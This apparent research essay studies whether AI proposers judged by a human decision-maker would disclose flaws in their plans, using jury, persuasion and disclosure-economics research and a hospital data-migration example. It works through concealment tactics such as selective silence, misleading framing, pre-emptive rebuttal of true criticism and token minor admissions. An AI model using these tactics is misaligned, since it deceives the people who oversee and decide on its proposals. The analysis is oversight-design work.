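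Robert Klonoff and Paul Colby give the opposite advice in their sponsorship theory, which Stanchi describes in detail in *Playing with Fire* (2008). They argue that jurors assume a lawyer is presenting the best possible case for the client, so if the lawyer raises a bad fact, jurors conclude that it must matter a good deal and that they have already heard it in its most favourable form. Suppose a woman suing for employment discrimination was also fired from her previous job. On this theory, her lawyer should leave out the earlier firing, even if he expects the other side to bring it up, so that he can tell the jury at the end that it is irrelevant.

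Sponsorship theory and the stealing-thunder research both concern facts revealed by the side they hurt, but they predict opposite reactions. The mock jurors in Dolnik and colleagues' experiments interpreted such a fact as less damaging, and Stanchi reports that disclosure helped the side that made it in nearly all of the trial studies. Stevenson's lawyer used her conclusion against sponsorship theory in court, so the essay is advocacy as well as teaching.

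The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. The Stetson essay notes that even Klonoff and Colby accept going first when the evidence could be "devastating". Another lawyer whom the prosecution cited against Stevenson advises silence mainly about convictions with little bearing on the charge, such as an old theft in a drink-driving trial. The remaining disagreement is mostly about marginal facts, which might seem more important than they are if a lawyer raises them.

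Stanchi concludes that it is generally better for a lawyer to volunteer bad information early and rebut it directly, but that a lawyer whose rebuttal is weak or missing may do better to say nothing. If AI proposers followed the same advice, they would disclose the flaws they could fix. The Proposer would mention the lost entries if nurses could keep a paper record overnight, and leave them out if it had no remedy. The director would then hear least about the flaws without a remedy, which should worry her most.

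Stanchi observes that most lawyers do not volunteer adverse information when the rules don't require it and the other side is unlikely to raise it. She cites a 1972 survey of the District of Columbia bar in which 93 per cent of lawyers said they would not disclose an unfavourable legal authority, such as an earlier court decision, that their opponent had failed to cite. The survey is old and covers only law, which a judge can look up. Lawyers might be even less forthcoming about facts that only their side knows.

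Around 1980, the Kutak Commission, which was revising the American Bar Association's rules of conduct, proposed that lawyers disclose any legal authority that would probably have a substantial effect on an important issue. The existing rule covered only directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction. Opponents argued that the change would make lawyers serve the public rather than their clients, and predicted that lawyers would routinely ignore it. The ABA kept the narrower rule.

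### If the reward disappears

Suppose the director knows about the tactic and judges the one-night switch the same way whoever reports the lost entries. She makes a better decision about the plan, but the Proposer has lost a reason to tell her about the flaw. If it stays silent and the Rival exposes the flaw, it does no worse than if it had confessed. If the Rival misses the flaw, the Proposer keeps an approval it might otherwise have lost. The credit that jurors give a candid lawyer may be undeserved, but it also rewards him for disclosing weaknesses, and a Judge who removes that reward without replacing it should expect to hear about fewer of them.

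How much the director would lose by no longer giving credit for admissions depends on what that credit encourages. Some of it encourages specific admissions, which did better than vague ones in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. But a Proposer can also earn credit by describing a minor flaw in detail or saying how much it values honesty, and the director loses little if it stops doing that.

The director could treat a concealed flaw as evidence about the rest of the plan instead of rewarding the Proposer for revealing flaws first. She would give the lost entries the same weight whoever reported them, but if the rehearsal log showed that the Proposer had known about them and said nothing, she would also check its cost estimate and schedule more closely, or trust them less. Souter objected to letting jurors infer concealment because Ohler had not been concealing anything improperly, but the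 log would show whether the Proposer had. This penalty would still work if the director were warned about the tactic, because it does not rely on her overestimating anyone's honesty. But it applies only when somebody finds the flaw and checks the log.

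## Is a message more persuasive when it mentions the case against it?

The hospital's Rival may never discover the lost entries, so disclosing them has to work better than not mentioning them. Persuasion researchers have studied a similar comparison since the Second World War. They call a message *one-sided* if it gives only arguments for its position, and *two-sided* if it also mentions arguments against it.

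### Soldiers and the war with Japan

Early in 1945, the US Army wanted its soldiers to expect a long war against Japan after Germany's defeat. Psychologists doing research for the Army tested two radio programmes that argued for this view (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, *Experiments on Mass Communication*, 1949). One programme gave only reasons to expect a long war. The other gave the same reasons but also discussed reasons to expect a short one, such as America's naval victories.

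Mentioning the other side might raise doubts that a soldier had never had. But many soldiers already had those doubts or would soon hear them elsewhere, and they might dismiss a programme that left them out. In the experiment, the one-sided programme worked better on men who already expected a long war, and the two-sided programme worked better on the rest.

Neither programme mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan. The omission did more harm to the two-sided programme, because men noticed it more readily when the programme had covered both sides. Presenting only part of the opposing case is therefore risky when the audience already knows what is missing, but the hospital's director does not know.

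### Objections with and without an answer

Later researchers got conflicting results, partly because "two-sided" covered two kinds of message. *Refutational* messages mention an opposing argument and answer it, while *nonrefutational* messages mention it without answering it. Allen made this distinction in *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (1991), which pooled the results of earlier experiments. He found that refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones and that nonrefutational messages were less persuasive. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990) had reported the same order in an experiment with 17 messages.

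Allen also tested two theories. One, based on the central and peripheral routes to persuasion, predicted that the result would depend on whether the audience already favoured the message, much as the Army study suggested. The other, the discounting hypothesis, holds that people give less weight to a speaker who seems to ignore the other side. Allen's results fitted the discounting hypothesis better. But discounting can't be the whole explanation, since a speaker who mentions an objection without answering it hasn't ignored the other side, yet is less persuasive than one who mentions no objections.

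O'Keefe (1999) repeated the analysis with 107 studies and about 20,000 participants, again separating messages by whether they tried to refute the opposing arguments. His *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the main results. In 42 studies, refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of r = .08. In the other 65, nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with r = −.05.

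Both effects are small. If half of all readers agreed with a message, an r of .08 would mean that about 54 in 100 agreed after reading the version that answers an objection, compared with about 46 in 100 after reading the one-sided version. An r of −.05 would mean that about 47 in 100 agreed after reading the version that leaves an objection unanswered, compared with 52 or 53 after reading the one-sided version.

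O'Keefe also compared how credible the messages seemed, and separated advertisements from messages on other subjects, such as political questions. Answering objections generally made a message more credible as well as more persuasive. Mentioning objections without answering them made advertisements more credible but had little effect on how persuasive they were. On other subjects, it made messages less persuasive and no more credible.

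One likely reason is that people expect advertisements to praise the product, so an admission surprises them. An admission in a hospital plan may impress the director if she thinks of the Proposer as a salesman, but if she thinks of it as an adviser whose job includes listing risks, she may simply count the flaw against the plan.

O'Keefe sees no general conflict between arguing well and persuading, because good argumentative practice requires people to defend their views against objections, and those who do so persuade slightly more. He regards raising an objection without answering it as closer to evading the duty to defend one's position. That seems fair when the speaker could have answered, but some plans have flaws that nobody can answer yet. A Proposer that admits such a flaw behaves better than one that hides it but, on these averages, persuades less.

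### Small effects that vary a great deal

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, compared these results with those for other choices a persuader faces, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median difference between the better and the worse option was about r = .10, which they liken to a gap of three points on an IQ scale.

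Of the 30 choices, whether to mention the opposing case made the least difference on average (r = −.002). This figure combines all 107 of O'Keefe's studies, so the gain from answering objections and the loss from raising them without answering them almost cancel out.

The results also varied widely around the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95 per cent *prediction interval* for each choice, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study should fall 95 per cent of the time. For sidedness it ran from −.277 to .273, so mentioning the other side could help noticeably in one case and do about as much harm in another. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative effects. One of the two exceptions was the amount of evidence, where more was reliably better than less (r = .225). A Proposer with room for one more paragraph would on average gain more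 by adding support for its plan than by discussing a weakness, even one it could answer.

Looking at particular kinds of message or audience didn't make the effects much more predictable. In 90 of the 93 such groups that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, the interval still included both positive and negative effects. So r = .08 gives us little idea of how one hospital director would react to one plan.

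Small effects could still matter in training, even if they don't predict what a single director will decide. O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that small effects can have large consequences over time and at scale, and a developer might train a system on many thousands of approvals. The system could also learn which admissions work on hospital directors, which an average over all topics can't show. The effects might then be larger than those in the meta-analyses, but we can't tell from the meta-analyses whether admissions would make a proposal more or less persuasive.

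### The broken chocolate bar

Research on advertising gives more support to admitting weaknesses. Eisend (2006) pooled studies of two-sided advertisements and found that such advertisements made the source more credible, improved attitudes to the brand and increased people's intention to buy. O'Keefe and Hoeken left his meta-analysis out of theirs because it counted several measurements from the same participants as separate results, which can give some experiments too much weight.

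Costa Filho found in three experiments that two-sided advertisements, which admit a weakness in the product, seemed more credible to sceptical consumers and made them more willing to buy. But such advertisements typically concede a less important feature. According to Crowley and Hoyer (1994), answering the admitted weakness matters more when it concerns something buyers care about.

Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, asked whether a trivial flaw could make a product more attractive. They expected this to happen only when people gave the product little thought and heard about the flaw after something good. In their first experiment, 141 people read an online description of hiking boots. Some read that the boots came in "only two colors," while others read that they came in many. Half also had to count how often they looked away from the screen, which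 left them less able to think about the boots.

In the second experiment, a researcher on a university campus offered students chocolate bars at about half price. Some students were about to sit an exam, and others were just walking by. For some students the bar was slightly broken, and the researcher said so after describing its good points. The third experiment used a description of elegantly designed champagne glasses, one version of which said that the glasses did not come in a hard box. This time the researchers used a questionnaire to separate people who tend to judge quickly from people who tend to analyse.

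| Product and measure | Little thought, no flaw | Little thought, flaw | More thought, no flaw | More thought, flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots: interest in buying (1–7) | 3.29 | 4.26 | 4.24 | 3.36 |
| Chocolate: bars bought per student | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Glasses: willingness to try (1–5) | 2.74 | 3.83 | 3.94 | 2.83 |

In all three experiments, the flaw helped among people who gave the product little thought and hurt among the rest. Students on their way into an exam bought about twice as many chocolate bars when the bars were broken.

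A fourth experiment varied only whether participants saw a photograph of the boots beside a slightly damaged shoebox before or after reading a list of good features. Distracted participants rated the boots higher when they saw the box last (2.17 against 1.45, on a scale from −3 to 3), while the others gave almost identical ratings either way. The distracted participants who saw the box last also thought better of the good features. Ein-Gar and colleagues suggest that a small flaw makes distracted people reconsider the good impression they have just formed, and that they become more convinced of it because the flaw is too weak to change it.

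The samples were small (83 to 235 people), and most of the differences in the table were only just statistically significant. The drop in sales among students who were walking by slightly misses the usual threshold for significance on a two-sided test (t = 1.92), although the researchers report it as significant. Still, the pattern resembles the one among mock jurors, who gave credit for an admission only when the recording was hard to follow.

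The flaw may not even need to be relevant. Shoham, Moldovan and Steinhart, in *Positively useless*, found that people liked a product more when its good reviews appeared beside an irrelevant one-star review. An irrelevant five-star review did not have this effect. With the one-star review included, people felt more confident that they had complete information. This is the most worrying of the advertising results for a Judge, because an irrelevant complaint makes her feel better informed about the product when she isn't.

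### Answering the critic in advance

Answering an objection may also protect a message against later criticism. In the early 1960s, the social psychologist William McGuire proposed that people resist a strong attack on a belief better if they have already read a weak attack and a reply to it. He called this *inoculation theory*, because a vaccine similarly uses a weakened form of a disease to prepare the body for the real one. He tested it on beliefs that people rarely hear questioned, such as the benefit of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People who had read an attack and its refutation resisted a later attack better than people who had read only arguments for the belief.

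*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* describes an experiment that applied the idea to a disputed subject. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, before and after reading one or more messages. Those who read only that nearly all climate scientists agree raised their estimates by 19.72 points. Those who read the same message followed by a misleading one denying the agreement raised theirs by only 0.51 points.

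Other participants read a warning between the two messages. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved a gain of 6.47 points, about a third of the original effect. A more detailed warning, which also explained what was wrong with the misleading message, preserved 12.71 points, about two-thirds.

In this experiment, the warning was right and the later message was wrong, but McGuire's theory doesn't require that. A Proposer that expects the Rival to ask about missing data could raise a weak version of the question first and answer it, and the director might then take the Rival's stronger version less seriously. This would be favourable framing aimed at the Rival as much as at the director, since it would weaken a true criticism before she heard it.

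### Two versions of the hospital plan

Suppose that the Proposer has not found out why the second copy misses entries and has no remedy to suggest. It could write:

> A one-night switch spares staff months of working in two systems. Hospitals sometimes worry about copying errors, so the software checks every entry it copies and recopies any that fail. Staff will need half a day of training.

Even if all of this is true, the check applies only to entries that the software copied, and the lost entries were never copied. The passage raises and answers an objection close to the real one, then mentions a minor flaw after a good point.

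Or the Proposer could write:

> In rehearsal, the second copy missed about one in 200 of the entries staff made overnight, including drug doses. We have not found the cause, and the new system does not show which entries are missing.

This version discloses a substantive weakness without refuting it. The studies suggest that if no Rival speaks, it will persuade the director less than saying nothing about the weakness would. The first version will probably do slightly better than silence, because it answers an objection. The half-day of training may help that version further if she reads in a hurry, but it may count against the plan if she reads carefully.

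The director could reasonably rate the second version lower, since losing drug doses is a good reason to reject a plan. O'Keefe makes a similar point about nonrefutational messages in general, which give the audience reasons to disagree. But if the director responds sensibly to bad news, proposers have a reason to withhold it.

The same research is somewhat encouraging, because a real remedy, such as having nurses keep a paper record overnight, would make the second version refutational. If the Proposer followed Stanchi's advice, it would mention the flaws it can already answer, and competing for approval would also give it a reason to look for more answers.

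It matters, though, whether the Judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. In the studies that O'Keefe pooled, a message only had to try to refute an objection to count as refutational, and an AI system can easily write a plausible reply to almost any objection. Experiments described in his 2002 paper show that strong arguments gain more of an advantage over weak ones when people examine a message closely. A careful director might ask whether the software also checks for entries it never copied, while a hurried one may be satisfied that there is a check. O'Keefe notes that a persuader with weak arguments does not want to encourage close examination.

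### The opponent who isn't there

In most of these experiments, people read a single message, with no reply from anyone, and immediately say what they think. Staying silent about a weakness is most attractive under those conditions, because the weakness stays hidden. The experiments therefore help estimate how much a Proposer loses by disclosing a flaw that nobody else would have raised, but they can't show how much it loses by staying silent when a Rival raises the flaw.

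The climate experiment is an exception. Its message about scientific agreement was very persuasive at first, but a single reply wiped out nearly all of the gain. The message wasn't hiding a weakness, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a speaker caught hiding one. But it does suggest that the director may prefer a different plan after the Rival replies.

The weaknesses in this research also differ in kind from the one at the hospital. Soldiers in 1945 could have thought on their own of reasons to expect a short war, and anyone can see that a chocolate bar is broken. The director can't work out the figure of one in 200 herself, because only the rehearsal log contains it. Mentioning an argument the audience already knows reveals much less than disclosing a private fact, so the average penalty of r = −.05 probably understates what the Proposer would lose by admitting an unsolved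 one-in-200 flaw.

In nearly all of these studies, as in the stealing-thunder experiments, the researchers also decided what the message would admit. In their models of two-sided reports, economists try to capture which weaknesses a persuader would choose to mention, given the risk of a reply.

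## When does it pay a self-interested proposer to disclose?

A small calculation shows what the Proposer's choice depends on. Its figures are illustrative rather than measured. Only their order follows the usual pattern in the experiments on stealing thunder, where silence is best if the flaw stays hidden and worst if it comes out.

Suppose the director approves the one-night switch with probability 0.8 if the lost entries never come up, and 0.4 if the Proposer keeps quiet and the Rival reveals them. If the Proposer makes a substantive disclosure, the probability is 0.6 whatever the Rival does, because the Rival has nothing left to reveal. If the Proposer uses favourable framing, such as the sentence about double-checking a few entries, the probability is 0.74 if nobody challenges it and 0.5 if the Rival corrects it.

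Call the exposure probability q. A silent Proposer gets 0.8 with probability 1 − q and 0.4 with probability q, and we can work out the value of framing in the same way:

- Silence: 0.8(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.8 − 0.4q
- Favourable framing: 0.74(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.74 − 0.24q
- Substantive disclosure: 0.6

| Exposure probability | Silence | Favourable framing | Substantive disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
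| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Silence is best for the Proposer until q reaches 0.375, where the first two lines are equal. Framing is best from there to about 0.583, and substantive disclosure is best above that. If the Proposer could only speak plainly or say nothing, it would switch to disclosure at 0.5. The option of framing therefore leads it to admit something at a lower q, but to admit the real flaw only at a higher q.

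With other figures, disclosure beats silence when q is greater than

(no-exposure value − disclosed value) / (no-exposure value − exposed value)

which here is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. The top line is what the Proposer gives up by raising a flaw that might have stayed hidden. The bottom line adds to that cost the benefit of revealing the flaw before the Rival does. The threshold depends on both. If the director reacted like the voters in Ondrus and Williams's study, who forgave the candidate almost completely, the threshold would be close to zero. If she reacted like Law's participants, for whom it made no significant difference who revealed the HIV infection, it would be close to one, and even a very capable Rival would not make disclosure pay.

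The most doubtful figure is the 0.5 for framing that the Rival corrects. It holds only if a vague admission still earns the Proposer some credit after the director has heard the real numbers. Observers of the cheaters judged a partial confession more harshly than none. If the director did the same, and corrected framing got 0.4 or less, framing would never beat silence, and the Proposer would go straight from silence to disclosure at 0.5.

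An exposure probability of 0.583 is also hard to reach. A Rival with a 0.8 chance at each of the three steps from finding the flaw to being believed would expose it with a probability of only about 0.51, in the middle of the range where framing is the proposer's best strategy. Four Rivals, each with a 0.2 chance of exposing the flaw, would together reach about 0.59 if their chances were independent. But four copies of one model would probably miss the same flaws, so their combined chance might be little better than 0.2.

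A remedy affects the proposer's choice more than any of this. If nurses could keep a paper record overnight, and the director then approved the disclosed plan with probability 0.7, disclosure would be better for the proposer than silence once q passed 0.25, and framing would no longer be the best choice at any value of q.

The calculation treats the 0.8 as a fixed reward for saying nothing. But a director who knows that proposers hide flaws might think less of a plan that mentions none.

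### What a sceptical Judge infers from silence

Suppose every proposer has to rehearse its plan, and the director can read any rehearsal log a proposer chooses to attach. Economists call this *verifiable disclosure*, meaning that a party can withhold a fact but can't fake one. Each log records how many overnight entries the plan lost per thousand, a whole number from one to five, and the director considers the five results equally likely.

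If she read nothing into a missing log, she would assume the average loss, which is three. A proposer whose plan lost one or two would then attach its log, since the truth is better than her guess. Knowing this, she will expect a missing log to mean a loss of three, four or five, which average four, so a proposer whose plan lost three will attach its log as well. That leaves four and five, which average 4.5, so a proposer whose plan lost four will also attach its log. She can therefore take a missing log to mean a loss of five.

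The Proposer at the hospital has exactly that result, since one in 200 is five in a thousand. It gains nothing by hiding the log from this director, because she has already assumed the worst.

This chain is known as *unravelling*. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) trace the economic literature on disclosure back to it and credit Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom imagined a salesman on commission who has several pieces of data about his product. He can leave data out or be vague, but he cannot misreport it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws or because he has to demonstrate the product. The buyer assumes that he withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

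Vagueness doesn't help this salesman, because a buyer who assumes the worst about missing data can also assume the worst that a vague statement allows. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) use the same reasoning in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* when they remark that their results would not change if a party could report any range containing the truth. On this view, the director should take "a small number of recent entries" to mean the largest number that anyone could honestly call small, so favourable framing would gain the Proposer very little.

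Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing, that the buyer can detect when the salesman has withheld something, and that the buyer knows the salesman's interests and draws the right conclusion from them. AI plans easily meet some of these conditions. The director knows that the Proposer wants her approval, and a language model needs very little compute to add a paragraph.

The facts are harder to verify, because a language model can invent a loss rate as easily as it can report one. The argument therefore applies only if the director can check the figure against a log that the Proposer could not edit. She also has to notice that something is missing. In the example she knows that a log exists and what it measures. A real director who knows little about databases may never have wondered whether a second copy could miss entries, and in that case the Proposer's silence about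 it would not make her suspicious.

Even a director who knows what to ask may not reason as the theory requires. The mock jurors who gave a lawyer credit for a forced admission had not thought much about why he made it, and unravelling requires several rounds of that kind of thinking.

### When the Proposer might not know

Unravelling also stops if the silent party might have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers are reluctant to release information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would affect their firm's price but not its future earnings. Economists take from his work the assumption that, with some probability, a manager has no information and cannot prove it. Investors who hear nothing then have to allow that the manager may be uninformed or may be withholding information.

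Suppose that only half of all proposers rehearse their plans, and that the director can't tell which. A missing log may come from a proposer that is hiding a bad result or from one that never ran a rehearsal, whose expected loss is still the average, three in a thousand. If the proposers with losses of four and five hide their logs, her best estimate for a plan without one is about 3.4 in a thousand. Proposers with losses of three or less still do better by attaching their logs. Those with four and five have no reason to disclose, because she would assume a smaller loss than their logs show.

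The Proposer at the hospital now gains from hiding its log, because the director expects a loss of 3.4 when the true loss is 5. This hurts the honest proposers that never ran a rehearsal, because she would have expected a loss of 3 if no one hid their logs.

Whether a proposer hides its log depends on how many proposers have one. If nine in ten had rehearsed, a missing log would much more likely be a hidden one, and the director's estimate of the loss behind it would rise to about 4.3. The proposer with a loss of four would then disclose, and only the one with a loss of five would hide. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that a single informed party discloses more as the audience becomes surer that it has information.

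AI plans probably fail this condition more often than any other. A system can generate a plan without testing it, and the director can't tell from the text alone whether a plan was never tested or did badly in its tests. Ignorance is also a more believable excuse for a general-purpose model than for a finance director discussing his own company's accounts.

A self-interested proposer may still want to test its plan, although the same reasoning might seem to discourage testing. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider a similar question. In their simplest case, getting evidence costs nothing and nobody can see whether an agent has it. He should then always get it, because he can still choose whether to show it. A proposer in that position would run the rehearsal and attach the log only if it looked good. The paper leaves open the case where evidence is costly and nobody sees the agent looking for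 it, which it describes as more complex.

### When both sides know the facts

If the Judge is not sceptical enough to make a proposer worse off for staying silent, an opponent might expose the plan's weaknesses instead. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when they can prove what they claim. They found that a decision-maker who reasons strategically, knows what matters and understands the parties' preferences may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who lacks those advantages.

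They identify an exception when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition can then reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for knowledge and sophistication. An online biographical article, *Paul Milgrom*, gives the conditions for the courtroom version of the argument. The parties must be equally well informed, both must have verifiable evidence of the truth, and one must prefer the decision that even a naive judge would reach if she knew everything.

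In the hospital example, suppose that the director believes whatever evidence she sees and never wonders what is missing, and that both systems hold the rehearsal log. If she is about to approve the one-night switch only because she hasn't heard about the lost entries, the Rival gains by showing her the log. If the Rival has exaggerated the danger by leaving out a remedy, the Proposer gains by describing the remedy. Whenever missing evidence would lead her to the wrong plan, the side that would win if she had full information has that evidence and a reason to show it to her.

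Under these conditions the truth comes out without anybody admitting a weakness. Dziuda (2006) notes, in describing the model in the working paper *Strategic Argumentation*, that when everybody knows the experts want opposite things, it does not matter how many unfavourable facts each expert discloses. The Proposer can leave the lost entries to the Rival. That would satisfy the director, but it doesn't answer whether a Proposer would disclose, and it fails as soon as the Rival knows less.

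At the hospital the Rival does know less, because it has never seen the log. This will often be true when AI systems compete, since each will have spent its time and computing power testing its own plan. Giving every Rival the same files, tools and test results would bring the situation closer to the one Milgrom and Roberts had in mind.

Their other main condition can fail too. Both hospital plans end with the staff using the new computer system. Suppose it displays allergy warnings badly, and the director would keep the old system if she knew. The Proposer and the Rival compete over how to make the move, but neither gains from telling her not to move. Two competing AI systems could examine each other's schedules in detail and say nothing about the shared flaw, even without an agreement between them. A third system that gained when the director rejected both plans would have a reason to mention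 it.

Milgrom and Roberts add that in other settings competition and sophisticated scepticism are enough for good decisions only together. That is demanding for a busy hospital director, because she would have to be suspicious herself when she might have hoped the Rival would make that unnecessary.

### Does a second informant make the first disclose more?

Milgrom and Roberts's result concerns what the Judge learns from both sides together. Kartik and colleagues studied what each side itself discloses, and whether it discloses more when someone else may also speak. They found that this depends on whether disclosing or concealing is costly.

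Their model has two or more senders and a decision-maker who wants to know whether something is true, such as whether the one-night switch is safe. As in Dye's setting, each sender may have evidence, and can either show it or claim to have none. Each sender wants her to believe one answer as strongly as possible, and the senders may favor the same answer or opposite ones.

The proofs rest on a result about disagreement. If two people disagree, each expects new evidence to bring the other's opinion closer to their own, on average. Suppose Anne thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the switch is safe and Bob thinks there is a 70 per cent chance. Anne thinks a perfect test has a 30 per cent chance of making Bob certain that the switch is safe and a 70 per cent chance of making him certain that it is unsafe. On average, she expects his estimate to fall to 30 per cent, the same as hers. Bob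 expects the test to raise Anne's estimate to 70 per cent, on average. Each expects a weaker test to move the other in the same direction, but less far.

A Proposer with private evidence is in Anne's position. Suppose its log implies a 50 per cent chance that the switch is safe, but the director would put the chance at 60 per cent if the Proposer said nothing. The Rival has an even chance of learning the truth and proving it to her. The Proposer expects that proof to bring her estimate to 50 on average, so by staying silent it expects her to end up halfway between 60 and 50, at 55.

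| | No cost | Concealing costs 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from silence without a Rival | 10 | 2 |
| Gain from silence with the Rival | 5 | −3 |

When neither disclosing nor concealing has a cost, the Rival halves the Proposer's gain from silence, but the Proposer hides its log with or without the Rival. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that, without these costs, each sender discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone. In the right-hand column, where concealing has a cost, the Proposer discloses its log only if there is a Rival.

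The opposite happens if the Proposer loses the 8 points by disclosing. Suppose silence would leave the director at 40 per cent, so the Proposer wants to show her its evidence for 50. Without the Rival, it gains 10 points by disclosing and loses 8, so it discloses. With the Rival present, she would reach 45 on average even if the Proposer stayed silent. Disclosing would then gain it only 5 points, so it stays silent and lets the Rival inform her. In this case the decision-maker can end up worse off with a second sender, even one whose bias is opposite to the first's.

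These examples hold fixed what the director infers when a sender discloses nothing. In the full model, that inference changes as the senders change what they disclose, but the direction of each result is the same.

The result on costless messages is compatible with the calculation at the start, in which a higher exposure probability eventually made disclosure worthwhile. The Judge responds differently in each to a flaw that the Rival reveals. Kartik and colleagues' decision-maker draws the same conclusion from a piece of evidence whoever produces it. In the calculation, the director approved the plan 60 per cent of the time if the Proposer revealed the flaw and 40 per cent if the Rival did. That gap penalises the Proposer for concealment, but only when the Rival exposes the flaw. If the director ignored who revealed the flaw, the exposed value would equal the disclosed value, and the threshold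 in the formula would rise to one.

The important practical question is therefore which kind of disclosure cost an AI proposer faces. Kartik and colleagues count the time, effort and outside experts needed to certify information as costs of disclosure. For an AI system, admitting a flaw takes almost no time or effort, but a rehearsal that proves how large the flaw is may be expensive. If the director accepts only two pages, every line about a flaw also takes space from the argument for the plan.

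Concealing a weakness can lead to guilt, a damaged reputation, and punishment if the truth comes out. The paper's example is Honda, which the American road-safety regulator fined $70 million in January 2015 after the company failed to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Guilt seems an unreliable basis for predicting what language models will do. Whoever runs the competition could deliberately create the other two consequences by penalising proposers whose logs later turn out to contain flaws they didn't disclose. In this model, a Rival adds to the effect of such a penalty, so the two are worth using together.

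The main result does not depend on which system goes first. If the Proposer submits its plan and the Rival then replies, a better-informed Rival still makes the Proposer disclose more when concealing directly lowers the Proposer's payoff, and less when disclosing does.

Two other assumptions fit AI plans less well. The first is that the senders' evidence is independent, given the truth. Two systems trained on similar data may tend to notice and overlook the same things, and Kartik and colleagues show that some of their conclusions change if the senders have identical evidence. The second is that senders value each point of the decision-maker's confidence equally. The director gives a yes or a no, so a small rise in her confidence can matter a great deal to a sender, but only if she is close to deciding. The results that involve costs may or may not hold with that kind of payoff.

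Outside information also has mixed effects in financial markets. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (2023), Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith model a manager who can disclose to investors with private information. The manager discloses news only if it is good enough, but more public information can lead to more voluntary disclosure, which they describe as contrary to common intuition.

### Admissions that a careful Judge ignores

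So far, each party has had one fact to show or hide. A real plan has many strengths and weaknesses, and a Proposer can disclose some and omit others. *Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda 2011, published version) shows that a biased expert always does this, even if no rival threatens to expose anything.

An expert advises a decision-maker choosing between two options. The expert knows every argument for each side and can prove any of them. The decision-maker doesn't know how many arguments there are, so she can't tell when he has left some out. He may be honest and reveal them all, or he may be a persuader who wants her to choose a particular option whatever its merits.

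A persuader who mentioned only favourable arguments would reveal his bias, because an honest expert would rarely find that every argument pointed the same way. So he reveals all the arguments for his own side and some against it. One of Dziuda's examples is an advertisement for the database software dBase IV that admitted the product cost more than its competitors and was worse at handling errors.

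The decision-maker knows that a persuader would do this, and in equilibrium (when neither could do better by changing their behaviour) the unfavourable arguments in his message do not influence her. The 2006 version explains why. Someone who admits only one unfavourable argument may be an honest expert with a very good option, which should raise her opinion of the option, or a persuader who has hidden many other unfavourable arguments, which should lower it. In equilibrium these effects cancel out exactly, so she considers only the number of favourable arguments.

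As an invented example, suppose that a message with ten arguments for an option could come from a persuader if it admits up to three weaknesses. Whether the message admits none, one or three, the listener rates the option as if it had ten strengths and three weaknesses. If the message admits four, she knows that the expert is honest, because no persuader would admit so many. She believes him completely, but ten strengths and four weaknesses are slightly worse than ten and three, so his honesty doesn't earn the option a better rating.

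This suspicion also hurts the persuader. Sometimes his option is the better one but he has few arguments for it, and the decision-maker rejects it because she suspects that he has hidden the case against it. Dziuda also finds that a persuader exaggerates more when the decision-maker expects him to be honest. A developer who convinced the public that its systems were candid would therefore give any biased ones more room to mislead.

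A decision-maker benefits from knowing the subject because she has a better idea of how many arguments there should be. She may even learn more from a less knowledgeable expert than from a more knowledgeable one. The less knowledgeable expert has seen fewer arguments, but she can estimate more accurately how many he is withholding, which can matter more if he is likely to be biased.

The model fits an AI proposer in several ways. The director doesn't know how many risks a data migration has, and she may think the Proposer could be either an honest adviser or a salesman. Dziuda's honest expert doesn't have to be naive, because the main results also hold if he wants the best outcome for the decision-maker.

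Dziuda's model gives every argument equal weight, so it doesn't matter which ones the expert admits, but some of a plan's weaknesses matter more than others. If the Proposer at the hospital has to admit three flaws out of six to look honest, it can choose the half-day of training, the overtime bill and the change to the login screen. It then makes a plausible number of admissions without disclosing anything substantive.

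Dziuda's decision-maker also reasons much more carefully than the students who trusted the politician Brian more for confessing. If people give a persuader credit for admissions when this decision-maker would not, the persuader has even more reason to include a few.

In Dziuda's model, the expert admits weaknesses even without a rival, so a researcher can't assume that every flaw an AI Proposer admits is due to competition. The Proposer might have listed the same minor flaws without a Rival. An experiment that compares its plans with and without a Rival should therefore record which weaknesses it admits as well as how many.

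### Plans that are easy to defend

In all of these models the plan already exists, and the proposer chooses only what to reveal about it. An AI system that writes plans can also choose one that will be easy to present. Ben-Porath and colleagues studied an agent who picks a project and may later get evidence of how it turned out, which he can show to an observer or hide. The observer does not see which project he chose, and the agent's reward depends at least partly on what the observer believes.

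In their example, the agent cares only about the observer's belief. He can choose a safe project that always yields 4 or a risky one that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 3. He would be better off if he could commit to the safe project.

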